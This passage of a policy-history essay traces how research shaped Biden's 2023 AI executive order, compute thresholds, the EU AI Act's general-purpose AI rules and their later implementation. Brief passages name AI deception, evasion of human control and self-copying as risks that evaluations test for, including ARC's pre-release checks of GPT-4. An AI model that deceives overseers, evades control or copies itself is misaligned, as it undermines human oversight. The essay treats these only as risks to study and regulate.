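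In May the White House called in the heads of four AI companies, and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, propose a federal agency that would license the most capable models. On 24 May Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, arguing that developers should test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or deceiving people, and separately for its tendency to use them. They said developers should use the results to decide whether to continue training and whether to release the model. A week later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

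*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, appeared on 6 July 2023. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It recommended safety standards, a duty to register and report such models to the government, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. On 21 July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by outsiders.

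OpenAI let outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release, including the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that checked whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues came later, two months before the White House commitments, and several of Shevlane's co-authors worked for companies that made those commitments. The paper probably did more to give an existing practice a clear rationale, and a name that officials could use, than to start it.

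Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for AI on 8 September. On 19 September Jeff Alstott, who directed a technology and security centre at the policy research institute RAND, gave six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October.

### Where the order's ideas came from

The order required companies to report the training of any "dual-use foundation model" to the government and to share the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). An amount of training computation above which legal duties apply is called a compute threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

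The 10^26 figure had appeared in print less than four months earlier, in an appendix by Anderljung and colleagues on how a regulator might define frontier AI. They suggested a simple rule that would cover any foundation model trained with more than a set number of operations, and gave 10^26 as an example. OpenAI researchers had already charted the computation used by well-known AI systems in 2018. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, later one of Anderljung's co-authors, and Jack Clark had argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments needed their own ways of tracking the technology.

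The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so anyone who wanted a round number that would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones might have picked 10^26 independently.

The order's wording is better evidence. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it might do, giving as examples helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper had also listed weapons made by non-experts, offensive cyber capabilities, and evading human control through "deception and obfuscation". Two groups are less likely to arrive at that phrase separately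 than to worry about the same dangers. Either the drafters had the paper or something derived from it, or both texts drew on a common source. The paper also listed persuasive disinformation, which is not among the order's three examples.

The drafters also made their own changes. They required companies to count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by switching from one number format to the other. They found a legal basis in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

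The evidence that RAND influenced Biden's executive order includes testimony as well as the order's resemblance to RAND's recommendations, though the testimony is secondhand and partisan. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, above all for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations from the September hearing. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson as saying that RAND exists to do research and then share it.

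Cruz's count of six needs some caution, because he opposed the order as a threat to free speech and wanted to show that a small network had written it. RAND gave a milder account but confirmed that its staff advised the White House on the text. It is unclear how much of that advice originated with them. A recommendation presented on 19 September, six weeks before the signing, may record what RAND had already told the drafters in private, or what the drafters had told RAND. By then the important exchanges were probably happening in drafts and phone calls, with publication coming afterward.

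Funding is weak evidence of influence here. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on extreme risks from AI, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Matheny could allocate it as he chose, and part went to research for policymakers on emerging technology. The gift came in the month of the signing, so it can hardly have paid for the September recommendations, although Cruz put the foundation's gifts to RAND for the whole year at $16 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, as replying that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

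Evaluations were less ready than the compute threshold. Shevlane and colleagues had explained why governments should want tests for dangerous capabilities, but there was no agreed set of tests that a government could require. The October 2023 executive order therefore gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines. A study published in February 2024 on how to test models for help with bioweapons would have been too late for the order but in time to inform the guidelines, which were due that July.

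Altman publicly supported licensing, a Senate proposal included it and the July paper discussed it, yet it did not get into the order. A president can use an old statute to demand information, but almost certainly could not create a general licensing system for AI models without a new law from Congress, even though the idea was ready on paper.

The wider literature was also uneven. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field from late 2023, lists existing proposals for licensing, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on computing power, pauses and new international bodies. It also reports that research describing the problem was better organised than work on drafting concrete proposals, and that much relevant work was unpublished. A drafter with a few weeks to work could have found many accounts of why advanced AI was dangerous, but far fewer provisions to copy.

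### Bletchley, the safety institutes and the Senate

Britain changed course faster than the United States. On 29 March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. In June it chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay two months earlier urging governments to slow the race to build "God-like AI". *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people described AI as a threat to humanity.

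Ministers and company heads met for a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. The US government announced its own institute, inside NIST, on the first day of the summit.

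Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems, and their proposal is the clearest written forerunner of these institutes. Whittlestone worked at a British think tank that advised the government on extreme risks, and Clark had co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institutes wanted to test. It is plausible that their proposal influenced the institutes, but the evidence is circumstantial. Governments have long set up public laboratories to test drugs, aircraft and weapons, so they could have had the idea independently.

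Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer chose to educate members before asking them to legislate. He and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "insight forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. In a roadmap published on 15 May 2024, the four senators asked Senate committees to write legislation on many subjects. Its most definite figure was $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development.

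That figure came from a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Research funding was also among the four solutions that Schiff had found most often in federal documents from before 2021. So after a year of unusual attention, the senators' firmest commitment was to the kind of measure officials had favoured before ChatGPT. The committees had little time to go further, because the roadmap appeared less than six months before a presidential election. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing a licensing law.

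### Were the companies the policy entrepreneurs?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the largest technology companies have used their market power and political influence to become key actors in the policy process. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in these companies, which were active in every stream at once and mainly served their own interests. Their sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), describes the companies as a new type of policy entrepreneur that works across all the streams, stages of policy-making and policy fields.

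On a research poster, Khanal and colleagues describe how companies influence the problem stream, meaning what people regard as a problem, by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work, and advertising in and sponsoring the press. In the policy stream, they argue, companies own the digital infrastructure that government already depends on, so the solutions they offer look feasible and cheap. Companies enter the politics stream through lobbying, money for political causes, and staff who move between companies and public office.

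DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* summarises some of the examples in the article. One is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she had raised concerns about large language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Another example, Amazon's ownership of the *Washington Post*, is wrong because Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the paper personally.

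This evidence shows that the companies had the means to influence policy, but it is much weaker evidence that they determined what happened in 2023. None of the mechanisms is tied to a particular decision that year. Altman asked for licences, but the order did not include them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both very prominent that year, were not yet the platform giants that the theory describes, though Microsoft, Google and Amazon had invested in them.

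Who wrote the 2023 papers may be better evidence for the poster's thesis than the general mechanisms it describes. Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind. So staff of the companies that the order would regulate helped write the texts that most resemble its provisions. This matters even if they acted in good faith, because they knew more than most outsiders about what could be tested. As a result, the order's main threshold lay above every model then on the market, which suited both the companies and the drafters.

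Lobbying figures fit the thesis but mostly describe a later period. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), the number of federal lobbyists who cited data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, and eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In a study of how AI companies influence regulation, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) find that one of the most common arguments is that regulation stifles innovation. Federal policymakers were already receptive to that argument, as innovation had been the leading theme of most federal documents on AI since 2016.

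RAND and Open Philanthropy were also policy entrepreneurs, seeking attention to extreme risks. Cruz saw them and the companies as a single camp, noting that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic. On this point Khanal and colleagues are more cautious than the phrase "super policy entrepreneurs" suggests. In the National University of Singapore's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools*, Taeihagh says he and his co-authors had expected more clashes between companies and governments and found something closer to symbiosis. The article adds that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still block the companies. The most defensible reading is that the companies were the best-equipped entrepreneurs of the 2023 window, but a small group of think tanks and foundations had more influence on the wording of the order.

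### What was left after January 2025

RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after the reporting duty had been in force for about a year. The order lacked the durability of the referendum measures because a president can undo an executive order with a signature.

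In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign rules that the department thought would burden American companies. Testing for dangerous capabilities, which Shevlane and colleagues had argued for, therefore continued on a voluntary basis and covered fewer dangers. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but continued to test models.

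The threshold outlasted the order because it was adopted elsewhere. California's SB 1047 used the 10^26 figure from its introduction in February 2024, while the order was still in force. Federal interest in measuring frontier models also returned in June 2026, when Trump signed an order that provides for classified benchmarking of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order only encourages giving the government early access to the models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

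## At which drafting stages could research still change the EU AI Act?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway between the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021 and the publication of the final text in July 2024. Researchers who wanted to influence the Act had a separate deadline for each institution that could still rewrite it. General-purpose AI is a useful case for finding those deadlines, because the Commission's proposal contained almost nothing about it and the final Act has a whole chapter on it.

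Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford University coined a similar term, "foundation model", in 2021, and the European Parliament used it in its draft of the Act.

### Who writes an EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law and publishes it with an impact assessment, a study of its likely costs and benefits. The Council of the EU and Parliament then each write their own version. In the Council, which represents national governments, officials from the 27 member states negotiate a text called the general approach, and the country holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. In Parliament, committees amend the proposal and then all the members vote. Negotiators from the three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament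 and the Council adopt the result.

Kai Zenner advised Axel Voss, a conservative member of Parliament who worked on the AI Act. For the Act, Zenner's *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* lists one Council working party and seven committees of Parliament, two of which led.

| Stage | Who could change the text | How a researcher could reach them | What the text contained on general-purpose AI |
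|---|---|---|---|
| Commission drafting, to April 2021 | Commission officials | Consultations, evidence for the impact assessment | A general call for suppliers to cooperate |
| Consultation on the proposal, August 2021 | Nobody directly | Written comments | The same |
| Council, to 6 December 2022 | The presidency and national officials | National ministries | An exclusion, later some duties for high-risk uses |
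| Parliament, to 14 June 2023 | Committee members, then all members | Meetings, draft amendments | Duties for all providers of foundation models |
| Trilogue, to 8 December 2023 | A small group of negotiators | Personal contacts, ready-made compromises | Two tiers, divided by a compute threshold |
| Final drafting and votes, to May 2024 | Officials and lawyers | Comments on wording | Nearly final clauses |

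### A gap that outsiders pointed out in 2021

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. It would have imposed strict duties on a system that screened job applicants but not on a spam filter. The Commission estimated that between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications would count as high-risk.

This design did not suit a model without a specific intended use. Zenner gives the example of SAP, a German software company, building a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and selling it to the city of Hamburg. Under the original proposal, SAP would have carried the duties for a high-risk system without knowing much about the underlying model, while OpenAI would have had to do little more than cooperate. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for a single task, such as classifying images, and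 expected companies that built high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers.

Anyone who wanted the impact assessment to cover general-purpose AI had to reach Commission officials before April 2021. The next chance to influence the Act was the public consultation on the finished proposal. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that in August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and other groups warned that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI.

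By then the Commission had published its text, so the comments could not change it. But the Council and Parliament still had to write their versions, and the comments raised a problem their officials could ask about. In Kingdon's framework, the groups acted as problem brokers. Uuk implies that these warnings prompted what followed, and the order of events is consistent with that, but officials could also have noticed the gap themselves.

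### The Council moves before ChatGPT

The Council took up general-purpose AI within three months, though accounts differ on what it did first. Uuk credits the Slovenian presidency with suggesting in November 2021 that such systems might need their own treatment. Kutterer, citing the presidency's progress report from that month, writes that it explicitly excluded them. Both can be right, since drafters have to name a subject to exclude it, but Uuk's wording makes an exemption sound like a first step towards regulation.

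France, which held the presidency next, took the opposite approach. Its consolidated draft of 15 June 2022 added a title on general-purpose AI systems, which extended some of the high-risk duties to their providers if the systems were used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept this approach but left the details to an implementing act, a later and more technical regulation. Kutterer explains that this avoided a clash between member states, whose views were diverging.

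The Council agreed its general approach on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Kutterer dates the text to 22 November, so ChatGPT can hardly have influenced it. The text's main weakness was that a company could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. According to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Council postponed the hard questions after large technology companies lobbied intensely for the duties to fall on the businesses that used their models.

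The Council adopted its general approach in December 2022, and its text was then fixed until the trilogue. A study of ChatGPT in January 2023 was too late to change that text, but it could still influence Parliament's, which was about six months behind.

### Parliament's delay

Members of Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members in charge of the Act, proposed to treat any AI that wrote complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Members eventually agreed on separate duties for providers of foundation models, who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, document any remaining risks, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to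 publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. If it had moved as quickly as the Council, it would have voted before most members had used a chatbot. *The EU AI Act*, a commentary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls this timing fortunate and asks how often legislators can count on it.

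The clearest sign of research's influence on Parliament's text is its definition of a foundation model, which largely followed Stanford's 2021 paper. Stanford's researchers had published the concept before legislators needed it, much as Kingdon would recommend. In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, a conference paper based on documents, a survey and interviews, Palaskas reports that members also drew on input from civil society and on Parliament's earlier resolutions on digital ethics. These findings are preliminary.

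Researchers had to compete with companies for members' time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Industry and trade associations attended 185 of them, and civil society groups attended about one in ten. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the proposal on general-purpose AI came up. The register doesn't record what was said, but it shows that a researcher who waited until spring was asking for a meeting when demand was highest.

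### Did ChatGPT catch legislators unprepared?

In Uuk's view, the gap was already known, and ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. He considers the story in many accounts, that ChatGPT came as a shock, incomplete. For example, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) states that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

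Uuk has a stake in this account. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. His version credits his employer with an early warning and presents a law he worked on as a success. But dates from other sources support him. Kutterer reports much the same sequence from the Council's documents, and the French draft came out more than five months before ChatGPT.

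Still, legislators who know about a gap may have no adequate way to fill it. Before ChatGPT, the Council's solution applied only to high-risk uses, was easy to avoid, left the details for later, and included no special duties for the most capable models. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was well ahead of the policy stream. Uuk is right that legislators had seen the problem, and Gstrein and colleagues are right in the sense that legislators had no worked-out regime for the technology that was suddenly getting so much attention.

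Uuk also describes Parliament's June 2023 position as a tiered regime, but *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), which coded each requirement in the successive texts, found that the position treated all providers of foundation models equally. Parliament added duties for generative models but did not sort models by capability. Sorting by capability gained support only in the trilogue, where outsiders had the least chance to comment.

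Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, including who appeared as a hero or a beneficiary. These narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that governments could control AI and called for coordinated regulation.

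In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used automated text analysis and close reading to study how the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and media articles shifted around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education, and risks that occur at scale.

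The findings are compatible, because people can recognize new risks without changing their basic view of what regulation is for. If Goldmann and Plümer are right, ChatGPT mainly changed which provisions members of Parliament were willing to write, while the reasons they gave for regulating stayed the same. A researcher would then have done better to present a new proposal as an extension of what Parliament already believed than to argue that AI had made its approach obsolete. However, official documents tend to repeat earlier language, so they could omit changes that were obvious in the committee rooms.

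### Grading companies a day after the vote

On 15 June 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) graded ten foundation model providers against the text Parliament had adopted the day before, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023).

They found 22 requirements for these providers in Parliament's draft and kept the 12 that they could assess from public information. These concerned the data, the computing resources, the model and its deployment. They scored each requirement from 0 to 4, so the maximum total was 48. The two lead authors independently scored every provider, and the whole team then settled the differences. The lead authors' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

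No provider came close to full marks. According to Tech Brew (2023), the open-source model BLOOM scored highest with 36 points, while Google's PaLM 2 got 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha received less than a quarter of the available points. Most providers scored poorly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Open models tended to score well on data and compute, and closed models on deployment.

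Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the requirements were realistic. They took the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's scores on each requirement and got 42 points, almost 90 percent of the maximum. Since at least one of the two already met nearly every requirement, they concluded that providers could comply. This is a reasonable argument for the 12 requirements they tested. But they left out some of the most demanding requirements because they could not assess them from outside, and they acknowledged that their scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. They also had to interpret the draft's vague terms themselves.

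The study came late for Parliament's position, though it could hardly have come much earlier, because the researchers needed a text to grade against. It was on time for the trilogue, which they had in mind when they wrote it. They advised negotiators to require disclosure of how people use the models and to consider applying this requirement only to the most influential providers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does with very large online platforms.

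Supporters of the draft could present the scores as proof that companies disclosed too little, while critics could use them to argue that Parliament was demanding what almost nobody did. Corporate Europe Observatory cited the study to explain why technology companies had reason to worry.

The Stanford team stayed in touch with legislators through the trilogue. On 1 December, five days before the hoped-for final round, Stanford CRFM (2023) published an exact proposal for the disputed clauses. It said the proposal was possible common ground for the negotiators rather than its idea of the best regulation. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues compared the proposal with Parliament's position and the final Act.

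| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Stanford, December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One set of duties for all foundation models | Two | Two |
| Basis for the upper tier | None | Demonstrated impact on society | Training compute by default, with other criteria possible |
| Main audience for disclosures | The public | The public | Authorities and businesses that use the model |
| Outside scrutiny | Involvement of independent experts | Independent audits, harm reports from users | Neither of Stanford's measures |
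| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover or €10 million | None proposed | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The shared two-tier structure is weak evidence that Stanford influenced the Act. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, had already proposed two tiers, and the Stanford team said it was following Spain. The team mostly didn't get what it asked for when the negotiators weren't already considering it, such as a threshold based on impact. It may have helped get impact onto the list of alternative criteria, which includes the number of users.

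### Who had access to the trilogue

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable foundation models" with regular outside checks. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain's proposal of 7 November would have given the Commission the exclusive power to enforce certain duties of foundation model providers and to demand access to the models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules and called for "mandatory self-regulation". Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that combined tiers with codes of practice for models with systemic risks.

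Outsiders saw little of the negotiations directly, though companies saw more than others. Corporate Europe Observatory used documents released by the Swedish government to show that Meta had sent member states a 134-page document in the negotiators' four-column format. The last column, where the negotiators put their draft agreement, contained Meta's wording. Microsoft sent governments a position paper on the tiers dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that the negotiators were considering them. In a paper that month, Google (2023) argued against thresholds based on size, users, compute or data, saying that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk.

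Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and only one with academics or research institutes. A later article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts the corporate share for the year at 78 percent, compared with 87 percent in the first count.

Two European start-ups may have had more influence than the American companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for Mistral AI, a Paris company only a few months old. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, twelve times between June and November 2023. The French and German governments then opposed binding rules for foundation models. After the deal, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

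Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and a count of meetings measures access rather than influence. Judging by the final text, the lobbying seems to have worked only in part. Google wanted no tiers, but the Act has them. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Providers must still publish a summary of their training data, though it need not deal with copyright specifically. Fines are higher than Parliament had proposed. On the other hand, Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts, the US government had suggested weakening them, and the Act does not require independent audits. Most of the other duties Parliament proposed apply only to the top tier, in reduced form.

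### Is evidence-based drafting possible in a trilogue?

Zenner's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary published by the Brussels think tank CEPS twelve days before the last trilogue round, argues that the trilogue was the wrong place to add provisions on foundation models, because evidence-based, participatory policymaking becomes impossible there. The commentary admires most of the Act and considers the new provisions competently drafted. However, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not considered any of them. Zenner notes that, under the EU's own lawmaking guidelines, the Council or Parliament should carry out a new assessment after making substantial amendments.

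The commentator suggested that legislators leave the matter to the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, or write a "sunrise clause" warning companies that regulation would follow if certain problems persisted. That would have given researchers more time, but it would also have relied on politicians returning to the subject after their interest had faded, and the evidence on referendums suggests that they often don't.

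Research could still have influenced the trilogue, though with difficulty. Parliament had already adopted some duties for foundation models in June, and the Council had dealt with general-purpose systems before that, so the subject was not new to the negotiators. Researchers also produced evidence while the negotiators were meeting. On 9 December, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) cited a new study by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, which estimated that compliance would add about 1 percent to the cost of developing an advanced model just below the level of GPT-4. However, the study came out in the same month as the deal, and only people who already knew the negotiators could have used it.

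The commentator's argument about participation is stronger. People can't comment on a clause they haven't seen, and the trilogue produced several clauses, including the compute threshold, that the public saw only through leaks.

### Where the figure of 10^25 came from

Under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). This threshold is a total, although Fortune (2023) described it as a number of operations per second. A company can estimate its total by multiplying its computers' speed by the time they spent on training. For example, 10,000 chips that each performed 10^14 operations per second would together perform 10^18 per second and reach the threshold after 10 million seconds, or about 116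 days.

The general idea of using compute to decide which models to regulate came from researchers. Kutterer credits it to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, though the paper she cites is a study of historical trends in training compute. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example of a threshold. In September The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers for the AI Act itself, with training compute as a stand-in for how general a model's abilities are until a better measure was found. On 30 October Biden's executive order put the 10^26 figure into effect. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), it was the first compute threshold in use.

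It is less clear how the negotiators got from there to 10^25. Kutterer reports that compute entered the debate late and that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, shows that 10^25 was in a compromise text by 7 December, the day before the deal. Nobody seems to have explained publicly who proposed it or on what evidence.

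No model on the market was above 10^26. Experts told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, that GPT-4 was the only one above 10^25, and Hacker put ChatGPT and Google's Bard at about 10^24. So 10^25 was the highest power of ten that covered any existing model, and it covered the most famous one. That threshold would have suited negotiators who wanted to regulate OpenAI and governments that wanted to spare their own start-ups. This is an inference from which models the threshold covered, and the negotiators may have had other reasons for choosing it.

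The choice of threshold greatly affected how many models were covered. The Future Society had expected about ten providers in its top tier, and Zenner lists eleven models that he thought would probably have counted as systemic in 2023. The final threshold initially covered only one. By August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues counted eight models above it, based on estimates by the research group Epoch. These included Mistral Large, whose developer had done much to shape the deal through lobbying.

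Researchers disagreed about whether compute was the right measure at all. Stanford CRFM preferred evidence of actual impact, such as the number of customers or of applications built on a model. Kutterer argued that the threshold would decay, since developers were already getting better results from smaller models by training them on more and better data. She also found the link between compute and societal risk unclear. The Future Society pointed out that companies know the figure in advance, because compute is a major part of their costs. Regulators need a measure like this to identify models before the public starts using them, which strongly supports using compute as a first filter but only weakly supports using it as the measure of risk.

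*(Training) Compute Thresholds*, published in May 2024, argues for using thresholds as a starting point that triggers closer scrutiny. It was five months too late to influence the choice of 10^25, but the Act allows the Commission to change that figure without a new law, so the paper could still be useful whenever the Commission reconsiders it.

### After the deal

Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 37 hours according to Breton (2023), *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. They agreed on principles rather than a specific text, which was a departure from usual practice according to *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials spent the following weeks turning the principles into clauses. Kutterer expected these technical talks to run until 9 February 2024, and Parliament had to vote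 by 25 April, its last session before the European elections.

This looked like one more chance to change the wording, and Kutterer's own paper, published in a provisional version on 12 January, is a small test of that. One of her main criticisms was that the draft limited systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, although most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller ones. She asked why a known risk that later became systemic should not count. The final Act still defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. One example can't show that nobody changed a clause that winter, but changing a central definition would probably have reopened the deal, and nobody had time for that before the elections.

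Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year, and legislators had left the details of how to meet them to a code of practice that nobody had yet written.

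## What could research still change once the EU text was fixed?

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its articles were settled, but legislators had left other bodies to fill in, interpret or update many of them. A paper published after the December 2023 deal was too late for the trilogue. It could still reach those bodies if its authors knew who would decide and when.

| Route | Legal basis | Who decides | Deadline | Use by early December 2026 |
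|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Article 56 | Independent experts write it; the AI Office and the AI Board of member states judge it | 2 May 2025; next review by 2027 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Compute threshold | Article 51 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None | Still 10^25 |
| Guidelines | Articles 6 and 96 | The Commission | 2 February 2026 for high-risk classification | General-purpose models in July 2025; high-risk classification in draft |
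| Harmonised standards | Article 40 | The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | April 2025 in the first request | Not ready when the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
| Scientific Panel alerts | Articles 68 and 90 | 60 independent experts, then the AI Office | None | Panel appointed in June 2026; no alert reported |
| Scheduled reviews | Article 112 | The Commission reports to Parliament and the Council | Yearly for two lists; August 2028 and August 2029 for wider reports | Wider reports not yet due |

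The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law on its own. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can take three more. A harmonised standard is a technical specification, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, reported that CEN and CENELEC were expected to need up to three years to write their standards. Researchers who want to influence a standard usually have to join a committee through their national standards body and stay for years.

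The reviews are the closest thing the Act has to a predictable window. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 112*, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. A report on the system of supervision is due in August 2028 and one on the whole Act in August 2029, and each is repeated every four years. A team that wanted to influence the 2029 report could spend all of 2027 collecting data.

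### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet those duties and show by other means that it complies.

The AI Office asked 13 independent experts to write the Code of Practice, and invited companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups to comment on each draft. Torchio and Goodger put the number of participants at nearly 1,000, while the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a figure of over 1,000. Some of the experts had written papers that circulated in 2023. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, whose July 2023 paper had offered 10^26 as an example of a threshold, and Rishi Bommasani, who had graded companies against Parliament's position. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most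 cited researchers in machine learning, chaired the group on technical measures against risk.

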